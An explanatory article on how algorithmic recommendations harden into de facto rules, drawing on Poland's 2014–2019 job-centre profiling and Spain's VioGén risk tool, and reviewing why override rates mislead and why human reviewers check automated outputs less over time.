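# How AI recommendations harden into institutional policy

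## What it means for a recommendation to become a rule

Many organisations give their staff a computer-generated recommendation for each case but leave the final decision to a person. For example, software rates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, or scores a loan application, and a judge or loan officer accepts or rejects the recommendation. Staff may follow the recommendations so regularly that the recommendations settle cases much as a written regulation would, even though nobody with the power to issue such a regulation has done so. Poland's job centres are a well-documented example.

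### Poland's job-centre profiles, 2014 to 2019

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry gave the country's job centres a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles of assistance. Money for training, work placements and business grants was short, and until then officials had rationed it through target groups that the law defined by a single trait, such as age or length of unemployment. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that the ministry complained this left front-line staff too much room for arbitrary choice. The ministry argued that a score would be uniform and objective.

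The score came from a questionnaire of 24 items. The software filled in eight from existing records, including age, sex, education, disability and length of unemployment. A job-centre employee, the client counsellor, filled in the other sixteen after an interview by choosing from fixed lists of answers. The ministry advised staff to keep these lists hidden from the person being interviewed. Each answer carried points, which the software combined into two measures, "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness", before assigning a profile.

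The profile determined what help an unemployed person could get. Profile I was for people likely to find work quickly, who made up between 2 and 5 per cent of the unemployed according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They had a limited choice of services but could apply for a grant to start a business. About two thirds of people were placed in profile II and could apply for the widest range of help. The rest, in profile III, lost access to nearly all the regular programmes. The law still allowed them a few special programmes and outsourced services, but job centres seldom ran these, so most people in profile III were offered nothing.

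The counsellor could change the profile, but she had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. Almost half of all counsellors (49.3 per cent) used the option at least once, but they used it rarely. AlgorithmWatch reports that early statistics showed changes in just under 1 in 100 cases, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a lower ministry figure of 0.58 per cent.

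According to AlgorithmWatch, staff made so few changes because they mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The workload figures support the first reason. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and in 2015 more than two thirds of the interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves at most fifteen seconds per question.

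Offices also differed in how they used the computer's result. In many, it was final. In others, counsellors treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. All the offices had the same software and worked under the same statute, so local management and habit must also have affected how they used the result.

Although formal changes were rare, counsellors still used discretion, much of which had moved into how they filled in the form. One question on the form was about what made it hard for the person to take a job, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. Some counsellors ticked whatever seemed closest, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska,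 2022), a later article by the same researchers, describes staff who disliked the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it.

The system lasted five years. Poland's Supreme Audit Office judged it ineffective and potentially discriminatory: the scoring treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to fall into profile III. According to *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020), auditors also found that in most of the job centres they inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions. The country's human rights commissioner had also gone to court. In June 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling method by regulation, and gave parliament twelve months before the provision lapsed (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok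 z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). Parliament abolished profiling the following April, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June 2019.

### Recommendation, default and de facto rule

The profile that the software produced was a *recommendation*, a course of action that a model or scoring tool proposes for a case and that a person may accept or reject. The *reviewer*, in Poland the counsellor, is the person with formal authority to make that choice. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change.

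A *default* is the outcome that follows if the reviewer does nothing or simply confirms. In Poland the recommendation was also the default, because the software's profile stood unless the counsellor typed in a reason to change it. But a recommendation can differ from the default. For example, a risk tool might recommend releasing a defendant whom the law keeps in custody until a judge acts, and the judge could then ignore the tool by doing nothing.

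A *de facto rule* is a pattern that determines the outcome of cases as a written rule would, although no one with authority adopted it. *Hardening* is the process by which an optional recommendation becomes a de facto rule and sometimes, later, a written one.

Poland had a written rule and something close to a de facto rule. Parliament had set by statute which services went with each profile. Officially, the counsellor decided whether a person belonged in profile III, with the software's help, and no law tied that decision to a given score. Yet in well over 99 cases out of 100 the score determined the profile, and therefore which services the statute assigned to that person.

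Much of the argument before the Tribunal was about how to describe this. The speaker of the lower house called profiling a technical step that settled nobody's rights. The human rights commissioner stressed that a profile could deny someone help that the job centre was offering to others. Both descriptions fit, because a recommendation can become a de facto rule by determining what help people receive, even if the procedure does not formally decide their rights.

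The clearest sign of hardening in the Polish record, more so than the override rate, is that staff came to speak of their own revisable decisions as an outside constraint. In a ministry survey of 327 job centres in 2016, 54.1 per cent found the system too inflexible and said that the closed list of services for each profile sometimes stopped them from helping people effectively. Flaszyńska rightly finds this odd, because although the list was closed, the counsellor had assigned the profile and could change it.

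Traces of the profiles remained after the law ended. When Flaszyńska wrote to every job centre in January 2020, one of the 317 that answered said it had introduced its own letter codes, with A for the old profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III. No service depended on such a code by then, and it is unknown whether the letters still affected who got help.

### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls such arrangements *quasi-automation*, the inclusion of people as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise fully automated decision system. *Rubber-stamping* here means accepting recommendations without examining the case. One of his examples is a border police officer who receives a list of passengers an algorithm has flagged. The officer may in theory ignore a name on the list, but in practice he searches everyone on it, partly because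 the police use the search results to test and tune the algorithm. He remains personally liable for each search.

Wagner proposes seven things to look at when judging whether a system is quasi-automated:

- how much time the person has for the task
- how well qualified the person is to do it
- how much legal liability falls on the person if the system fails
- what support the person gets
- how far the person must adapt to the system, instead of the system serving the person
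- whether the person has all the relevant information
- whether the person has the authority to change the outcome and regularly does so

Polish job centres did badly on several of these criteria. Counsellors had seconds per question, recorded people's circumstances using lists that did not fit them, and hardly ever changed a result. According to Wagner, a person who very rarely disagrees with the machine's result probably has too little agency.

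A low override rate is not enough to show that a recommendation has become a rule, because reviewers would also rarely disagree with a machine that was nearly always right. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, uses Wagner's term but looks at the reviewer's reasons instead. If a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The briefing treats this as *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It adds that operators may also let a recommendation stand because they fear the consequences for themselves of rejecting one that later proves correct. The reviewer's reasons are a more direct test than the frequency of overrides, but a much harder one to apply, since nobody logs why a clerk clicked "accept".

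Hardening is a change over time in which people stop weighing a recommendation that they once really weighed. It is related to quasi-automation, but an organisation can also build a quasi-automated system on purpose and have it from the start.

### How a recommendation might harden

One account of that change breaks it into four steps.

1. Reviewers check less. After a long run of recommendations that seem right, or under a heavy caseload, they stop comparing the recommendation with the file.
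2. Rejecting comes to cost more than accepting. A reviewer who departs from the recommendation has to explain herself and may take the blame if things go badly, while a reviewer who agrees has little to explain.
3. Managers and software fix the accepted answer. A performance target, a pre-filled field or a line in a manual turns what staff usually do into what the organisation expects them to do.
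4. Records stop showing disagreement. The file holds an outcome and a signature, with no trace of the reviewer's *independent judgement*, meaning what she would have decided without seeing the recommendation. Later readers cannot tell that there was ever a choice.

This is a hypothesis. The steps need not all occur or follow this order. A recommendation could harden into a rule only because overriding it is burdensome, even if reviewers read every file closely and disagree before signing. The process may also stall or reverse as staff grow used to ignoring the tool.

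The Polish case supports only part of the account. There is strong evidence that overriding a recommendation was burdensome, because the software included a justification box and a warning, and staff said they feared their supervisors. The records also hid some disagreement, because the system logged every formal override but not the cases where a counsellor chose answers to get the profile she wanted. The evidence that reviewers came to check less is thin. Flaszyńska writes that profiling became routine with time, but the ministry's figure of 0.58 per cent dates from roughly the first year, and interviews were already down to about five minutes in December 2014. These numbers suggest that the recommendation was hard to override almost from the start, and that the designers had built in much of that difficulty.

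### Three things that look alike

Suppose an outsider learns only that staff in some office accept nearly every recommendation. At least three quite different situations would produce that fact.

Staff may have good reasons to rely on a good model. A reviewer who has seen how the model performs on similar cases, and who checks for signs of its known failures, is using her judgement when she accepts a recommendation. Her acceptance rests on evidence and would change if the evidence did. Counsellors in Poland could hardly have relied on the formula in this way, because it gave them no forecast whose accuracy they could have come to trust. The ministry did not estimate anyone's chance of finding work. Officials and job-centre staff agreed the points in discussion, and the ministry then tuned the formula so that about 60 per cent of people would fall into profile II.

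Alternatively, staff may be accepting recommendations without examining the cases. As long as the model does well, an outside observer can't tell this apart from justified reliance. It may do no harm when the task is simple and the model is excellent, but it leaves errors undetected in cases the model wasn't built for. For example, a questionnaire with no entry for homelessness will misdescribe every homeless person who answers it, and only someone who examines the case can notice. An organisation that promises a human decision has also told people that someone will examine their case.

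In the remaining case, someone accountable has openly made the recommendation a rule. A legislature, a minister or a hospital board might decide that everyone above a certain score gets a certain treatment, publish the decision and answer for it. Staff who then apply the rule without considering each case are doing nothing wrong, because rules exist partly to spare them that work. For example, nobody expects a pensions clerk to judge whether the pension age is right for each applicant.

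A rule can be legitimate even when the model behind it is mediocre and the staff who apply it never think about it, because its legitimacy depends on who adopted it and how. Poland's old target groups were crude, since a person's age or months out of work are poor guides to what help that person needs. But parliament had enacted them, anyone could read them, and people who fell outside a group could see the cutoff and campaign to change it. The scoring rules offered none of this. They were kept in software and internal documents, and the ministry refused to release them until an administrative court overruled it in 2016. A de facto rule has an even weaker claim to legitimacy, because it has no author to hold to account and no text to repeal.

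Poland's Constitutional Tribunal made a similar distinction. It objected that parliament had left a matter affecting people's personal data to a minister, with almost no guidance, when it belonged in a statute. The tribunal did not hold that the scores were inaccurate, and it found no constitutional fault in the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. On that reasoning, the same questionnaire might have survived if parliament had written the essentials into the law.

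Adopting a rule openly lets people find it and challenge it, but does not make it fair. If a rule gives women and men different points without good reason, it is still unfair after parliament votes for it, and courts may still strike it down.

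## What an override rate does and does not show

Software can count overrides automatically, so the override rate is a convenient measure of whether staff still make the decisions. But a falling rate may mean that the recommendation is hardening into a rule or that the model has improved, and the rate alone can't show which.

### Rejecting right and wrong recommendations

Reviewers reject some wrong recommendations and some right ones. The share of wrong recommendations that they reject is the *catch rate*. The override rate adds both sorts of rejection together:

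override rate = (share of recommendations that are right × share of those rejected) + (share that are wrong × catch rate)

Suppose 90 per cent of a tool's recommendations are right in its first year, and reviewers reject 2 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 cases, they reject 18 right recommendations and 60 wrong ones, an override rate of 7.8 per cent. They accept the other 40 wrong recommendations, so 4 per cent of all cases are uncaught errors.

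Some years later, the override rate has dropped to about 3.7 per cent. In scenario A, the developers have improved the model until 97 per cent of its recommendations are right, and the reviewers work as before. In scenario B, the model is no better than before, but reviewers now reject only 0.5 per cent of right recommendations and 33 per cent of wrong ones.

| Per 1,000 cases | Year 1 | A: better model | B: less careful reviewers |
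|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations rejected | 18 | 19.4 | 4.5 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 60 | 18 | 33 |
| All overrides | 78 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 12 | 67 |

Uncaught errors have fallen by more than two thirds in office A and risen by more than two thirds in office B, but the two offices look the same in the row for all overrides.

Checking only whether the overrides were justified is even more misleading, because it would lead an auditor to praise the wrong office. In year 1, 77 per cent of overrides correct a real error. That share drops to 48 per cent in A, where the model improves and leaves fewer errors to correct, and rises to 88 per cent in B, where the reviewers slacken. The decline in B's reviewing shows up among the accepted recommendations, of which about 1 in 14 is wrong, compared with 1 in 80 in A. To find it, an organisation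 has to re-examine a sample of accepted cases or test whether reviewers notice seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations.

The override rate is more informative once someone has measured the model's error rate separately. Reviewers must override a recommendation to correct it, so the share of errors they catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If staff override 5 per cent of recommendations and 20 per cent are wrong, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers catch most errors, because they may be overriding correct recommendations, as some bail judges do.

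### Spain's VioGén and the 95 per cent

Spanish police use VioGén to rate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The interior ministry launched it in 2007, and it covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. An officer fills in a form, which had 35 risk indicators in the 2019 version. The software weights the answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the police must give, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button.

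The EDPS's 2025 briefing on human oversight cites Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) for the finding that officers followed the system in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas took the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona rather than measuring it, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a 2014 study. The figure therefore describes officers who were using an older form. Officials also gave a figure of about 95 per cent in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but it is unclear whether they had made a new count or were repeating the old one.

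Eticas takes the figure as a sign that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and let it replace their own judgement. It also cites 2020 work by Estévez Mendoza, who observed officers relying more on the automatic score when the pandemic added to their workload. The EDPS is more cautious. It says that so much agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether officers are judging for themselves.

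A 2016 study of 407 cases, summarised in Martínez Garay's *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (2025), gives some support to the favourable reading. One of the tool's developers was among the researchers. The software had rated 211 of the women at the lowest level, "unappreciated" risk, and only three of them made a new complaint within three months. Leaving nearly all of those scores unchanged would seldom have been a mistake.

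According to the interior ministry, 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those at low risk have reported further harm. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed and found that 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. Neither source shows how often officers catch mistaken scores. A low score is an estimate of probability, so later violence doesn't prove that the score was wrong. And nobody can count the women who are alive because an officer raised their score.

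The 95 per cent is also hard to interpret because officers may raise a score but never lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to let it stand, and the case counts towards the 95 per cent. This matters because the developers set the tool to miss as few women in danger as possible and accepted many false alarms in return. In the 2016 study, 196 women had a rating of low risk or above, and 179 of them made no new complaint within three months. Police protection may have kept some of them safe, so the ratings were not necessarily all wrong. Even so, scores that look too high outnumber those that look too low by about sixty to one in this sample.

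The one-way rule is still in force. *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), the protocol from the interior ministry's security secretariat that police have followed since 30 June 2025, leaves the final decision to the officer, who may disagree with the system but may only raise the level. Because a written rule already stops officers from lowering the level, the fact that they don't lower it is not evidence of hardening either way.

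The protocol also specifies that the software does not learn from its cases and that its cutoffs stay fixed while it runs. If overrides fell between two revisions of the form, the cause would therefore have to be a change in the cases, the answers or the officers rather than a better formula.

A revision to the software can lower the override rate without any change in the officers. In 2019 the ministry added a second scale, for lethal violence. According to Martínez Garay, when this scale indicates a high risk of homicide, the software automatically raises a woman's rating from "unappreciated" or low risk to medium or high. The software now raises some cases that an alert officer would once have raised by hand.

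### Disagreement that leaves no override

Reviewers can depart from a recommendation without overriding it. Each VioGén level carries compulsory protection measures, and officers may add any others they think useful. An officer who thinks a score is too low can therefore leave it unchanged and arrange more protection, and her decision will be logged as agreement.

An override count also misses decisions to close a case, which end regular monitoring without changing the risk score. Under the current protocol, officers may close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force, they have contacted the woman and reassessed the risk, and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. Martínez Garay calculates that at the end of 2021 Spain had 669 closed, or "inactive", cases for every 10,000 foreign-born women, against 218 for every 10,000 women born in the country. Foreign-born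 women suffer and report more partner violence, which would produce more cases of every kind, and cases also become inactive for other reasons, such as an attacker going to prison. But if officers' judgements contribute to the gap, the override rate will not show it.

Changing the inputs, as some Polish counsellors did, hides disagreement more thoroughly. Suppose reviewers openly change 1 per cent of results and quietly change another 5 per cent by adjusting the answers. The log will show 99 per cent agreement, although people changed the outcome in 6 per cent of cases. The altered answers also stay in the data, so anyone who later tests the model will overestimate how often its results matched the judgement of experienced staff.

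Officers using VioGén could lower a risk level without overriding it, by changing their answers on the form. Two police officers and the head of a forensic unit told Martínez Garay and her team that almost every item calls for the officer's own assessment, for instance of whether a man is excessively jealous or whether he forced the woman to have sex. Officers may also complete the initial form as many times as they need for up to 72 hours before the case file goes to the court, and only the last version enters the file. The official purpose is to replace "don't know" answers with facts, and most changes may do that. But an officer who believes the level is too high, and has no permission to lower it, could use the same rule to soften an answer, although the rule's existence is not evidence that officers do this.

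Officers' answers can differ without any intent to steer the score. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, an interior ministry book on VioGén, gives the form an inter-rater reliability of 0.734, where 1 would mean that assessors always agreed. *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, a study of a similar police questionnaire in England and Wales, found that victims' answers varied with the officer who completed it. The effect was strongest for questions about controlling and coercive behaviour and weakest for questions about physical injuries. An officer who accepts a score may therefore agree with it partly because her own view of the case went into it.

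### When the cases or the staff change

An override rate can also change because the mix of cases changes. In VioGén, the share of open cases at "unappreciated" risk fell from 68 per cent in 2015 to 45 per cent in 2021, according to a table from Eticas, which nonetheless describes the distribution of risk levels as stable. If officers always raised 6 per cent of scores at that level and 3 per cent of all others, their override rate would fall from 5.0 per cent with the 2015 mix to 4.4 per cent with the 2021 mix. The table shows that the mix changed enough to matter, but it counts open cases rather than individual assessments, so we can't use it to calculate the actual correction.

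Comparing override rates from before and after Spain's 2025 overhaul will be even harder. The government announced the changes that January, as The New York Times reported in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new protocol abolished the "unappreciated" risk level and left four, from low to extreme. Raising a woman from "unappreciated" to low used to count as an override. Because that step no longer exists, the new protocol alone could lower the override rate.

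Averages also hide differences between reviewers. In one passage Eticas writes that 95 per cent of *officers* left the score alone, but elsewhere it refers to 95 per cent of *cases*, and the slip changes the meaning. Suppose 100 officers handle 100 cases each. The override rate is 5 per cent if every officer raises five scores, but also if five officers raise every score and the other 95 raise none. In the second office, most women get an officer who treats the score as final, and whether anyone reconsiders it depends on who is on duty. Poland had a somewhat similar pattern, as about half of the counsellors never changed a profile.

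Staff turnover can change an office's override rate even when no reviewer's own rate changes. In a hypothetical office, experienced staff override 10 per cent of recommendations and recruits override 2 per cent. If experienced staff shrink from half of the office to a fifth, and everyone handles the same number of cases, the overall rate falls from 6 per cent to 3.6 per cent, although nobody has become less attentive. The recommendations may still have hardened into policy if recruits override less because they have never decided a case without the tool, but the remedy for that would be different from the remedy for fatigue among experienced staff.

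To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to follow the same reviewers over time, on comparable cases, with some independent check on which recommendations were wrong. None of the Spanish or Polish figures comes from such a series. The two VioGén figures are a decade apart and are not broken down by officer. Poland's count of changed profiles is a total for all counsellors, and its count of counsellors who had ever used the option does not show whether they used it less over time. The English and Welsh study compares officers with one another. Approval figures for the coding tool Claude Code are also relevant, though the setting is very different.

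Even basic figures are hard to get in Spain. Martínez Garay reports that the interior ministry's monthly statistics break assessments down by province, risk level and police force. Her list does not include overrides, and the data samples the ministry gave her team were too limited to test the tool's accuracy. Poland's log of changed profiles, by contrast, could have been used to track overrides over time.

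## Why reviewers check less as a system keeps being right

A simple calculation about the effort of checking gives reason to expect that reviewers will check less over time, as do experiments, mostly in laboratories and hospitals.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a recommendation takes time, and it helps only if the recommendation is wrong and the reviewer notices. A check therefore pays for itself when

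q × d × L > c

Here q is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and d is the chance that a check would find the error. L is the loss that a correction avoids, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes 5 minutes of staff time and finds 60 per cent of errors, and that each uncorrected error does harm equivalent to losing 200 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only while q, the probability that a recommendation is wrong, is above 5 ÷ (0.6 × 200), or about 4.2 per cent.

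The reviewer has to estimate q from experience. If she starts out thinking every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession puts her estimate at 1/(n + 2) after n recommendations with no visible error. Her estimate starts at 50 per cent and falls to about 8 per cent after 10 cases. After 23 it is 4 per cent, and she no longer has a reason to check. If a heavier caseload made each check twice as burdensome, she would stop after 11.

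Twenty-three checks that find no error are weak evidence that the tool is reliable. If the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and her checks find 60 per cent of its errors, she has a 24 per cent chance of finding nothing in 23 checks. About one reviewer in four would then stop checking a tool whose error rate is more than twice the break-even level. A reviewer who allowed for the errors her checks miss would stop at the 39th case instead, which would reduce her chance of being misled in this way to about 9 per cent.

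Once the reviewer stops checking, she may never find out that she was wrong, because the errors she accepts often stay hidden. For example, a homeless person whom a Polish job centre put in profile III could not know what a better questionnaire would have produced. If the reviewer counts cases with no reported error as correct, her estimate of the error rate keeps falling, to 0.2 per cent after 500 cases, whatever the true rate. Even if she realises that unchecked cases are not evidence of accuracy, her estimate stays at 4 per cent, which is still too low to make her start checking again.

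A reviewer is sometimes right to stop checking. If a check takes 5 minutes and catching an error saves 120, then checking 100 cases from a tool that is wrong once in 100 would take 500 minutes and save 120. But an average error rate of 1 per cent can hide a group of unusual cases in which the tool is wrong a fifth of the time, and there each check would save 24 minutes on average. This comparison of time leaves out what the office learns about the tool from each check, which is useful to everyone else who relies on it. It also leaves out blame and paperwork, which can make rejecting an error more trouble for the reviewer than letting it pass.

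### Attention and rare errors

Few reviewers do this sum, but people watch an automated process less closely even without it. Psychologists call this automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

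In a classic 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in when the system missed a fault. People whose automation had constant reliability caught fewer of its failures than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. The problem disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task. A counsellor with 234 clients and a form to fill in is closer to the volunteers juggling several tasks than to those who only watched the gauges.

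*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of these findings, including one that suggests a possible remedy. Operators monitor the automation better if they get control back from time to time.

Wrong recommendations are also hard to spot because they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that other laboratory studies have found miss rates of 40 per cent or more for rare targets.

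If reviewers missed wrong recommendations at the rates Wolfe's volunteers missed targets, improving a tool would help less than the drop in its error rate suggests. In 10,000 cases, a tool that is wrong 10 per cent of the time makes 1,000 errors, of which reviewers would miss 160. A tool that is wrong 1 per cent of the time makes 100 errors, of which they would miss 30. The tool's errors fall tenfold, but uncaught errors fall only about fivefold. In the formula, d falls along with q, and both changes reduce the value of a check. But comparing a recommendation with a case file is a different task from scanning a picture, and nobody has shown that the same rates apply.

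The effect does occur among professionals doing their ordinary work. In the mammography study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, radiologists missed cancers when 1 case in 100 was positive but found the same cancers when half the cases were positive. Lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the rare cancers were among what looked like real patients, while the half-positive set was obviously an experiment. The researchers add that caution about reporting very rare events is usually sensible. Fleck and Mitroff have suggested that some misses in the laboratory are slips of the hand by people who have got used to pressing "no". A clerk who has clicked "accept" two hundred times that day could make the same slip.

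Researchers have had little success removing the effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms, which in an office would mean more rejections of correct recommendations. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a study from January 2026, still describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

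There is less evidence about how reliance on current AI systems changes over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more on a system over time if it gave direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When it later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the claim that reliance grows but doesn't show how quickly.

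### When the recommendation comes first

A reviewer who sees the recommendation before opening the file may examine the case differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and note that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve an AI agent's steps one after another eventually stop paying close attention to them.

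*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, tests the order of events in a simulated welfare office. Four open-source language models played the reviewers and decided whether applicants were eligible. Separate equations tracked how each reviewer divided its attention and how its trust in the algorithm changed. Over 12 runs, the models made 16,070 decisions, about 134 per reviewer per day.

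In one version of the workflow, the reviewer saw the algorithm's recommendation at once, and in the other it first had to form a provisional assessment. Showing the recommendation first lowered the error correction rate in routine cases for all four models, by between 16.7 and 43.1 percentage points.

When the researchers made the algorithm more accurate on routine cases, reviewers relied on it more in unusual cases, but only if they saw the recommendation first. This fits the danger of relying on an average error rate, because a good record on ordinary applicants makes reviewers less careful with the others. Shifting attention also did not reliably improve decisions about applicants with missing documents or income from gig work, for whom human review is most desirable.

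The paper presents the simulation's results as directional evidence and as hypotheses for experiments with human reviewers, not as estimates of human behaviour. The equations for attention and trust assume how reviewers change, so the simulation cannot be evidence that real reviewers change in that way. The effect of order is more informative because it appeared in four different language models, though these may be more or less suggestible than caseworkers.

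### Loss of skill

A reviewer who starts checking again may find she has become worse at it. In the formula, if d falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile doubles to about 8.3 per cent, so her lost skill gives her another reason not to check.

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination and the doctor decides what to do about them. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer.

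*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the software was used. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

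Doctors may have started to search less actively. An earlier study by Troya and colleagues found that people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when the software was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something.

But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the groups probably remain. She also points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, roughly how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, which can strongly affect detection. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination.

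van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, accept that behaviour changed but dispute the word "deskilling". They call it skill reallocation: doctors practise less what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. On their view this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that they meant the study to generate hypotheses, and call for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

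A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

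| Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the temporary rise among less experienced doctors while they had the software. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

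The experienced doctors are the better match for the Polish group. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before removal (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with the Polish estimate of 0.69. It is uncertain whether the two measures are comparable. If they are, the Norwegian data make a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one.

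A three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted examinations, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues add that over three years doctors may improve or decline for reasons unrelated to the software.

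The Polish and Norwegian findings can both be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, the doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. That would do little to help an office whose staff use a tool every day, because they need their own judgement while they are still relying on the tool, whenever it gets a case wrong.

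*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. It is also unclear how far any of this applies outside medicine. A benefits officer's knowledge of what a missing payslip usually means may fade faster or more slowly than the perceptual skill of spotting a polyp in a moving image.

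### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

If seeing the recommendation first causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of simply accepting advice. The other two made people wait for the recommendation or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 participants, the forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with designs that immediately showed the recommendation and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

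Later results are mixed. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the system's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have been less willing to change an answer they had already recorded. An office that has reviewers record their own answers first could catch more of the tool's errors but also reject more of its correct recommendations.

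Making reviewers decide before they see the recommendation also removes much of the reason for having the tool, because they must work through every case, including the many that the tool gets right. On the earlier illustrative figures, with a tool that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, working through 1,000 cases would take 5,000 minutes and save 1,200. Managers who bought the software to get through more cases are unlikely to accept that for long, and staff under pressure can get around the rule by entering a hasty first answer and changing it when the recommendation appears.

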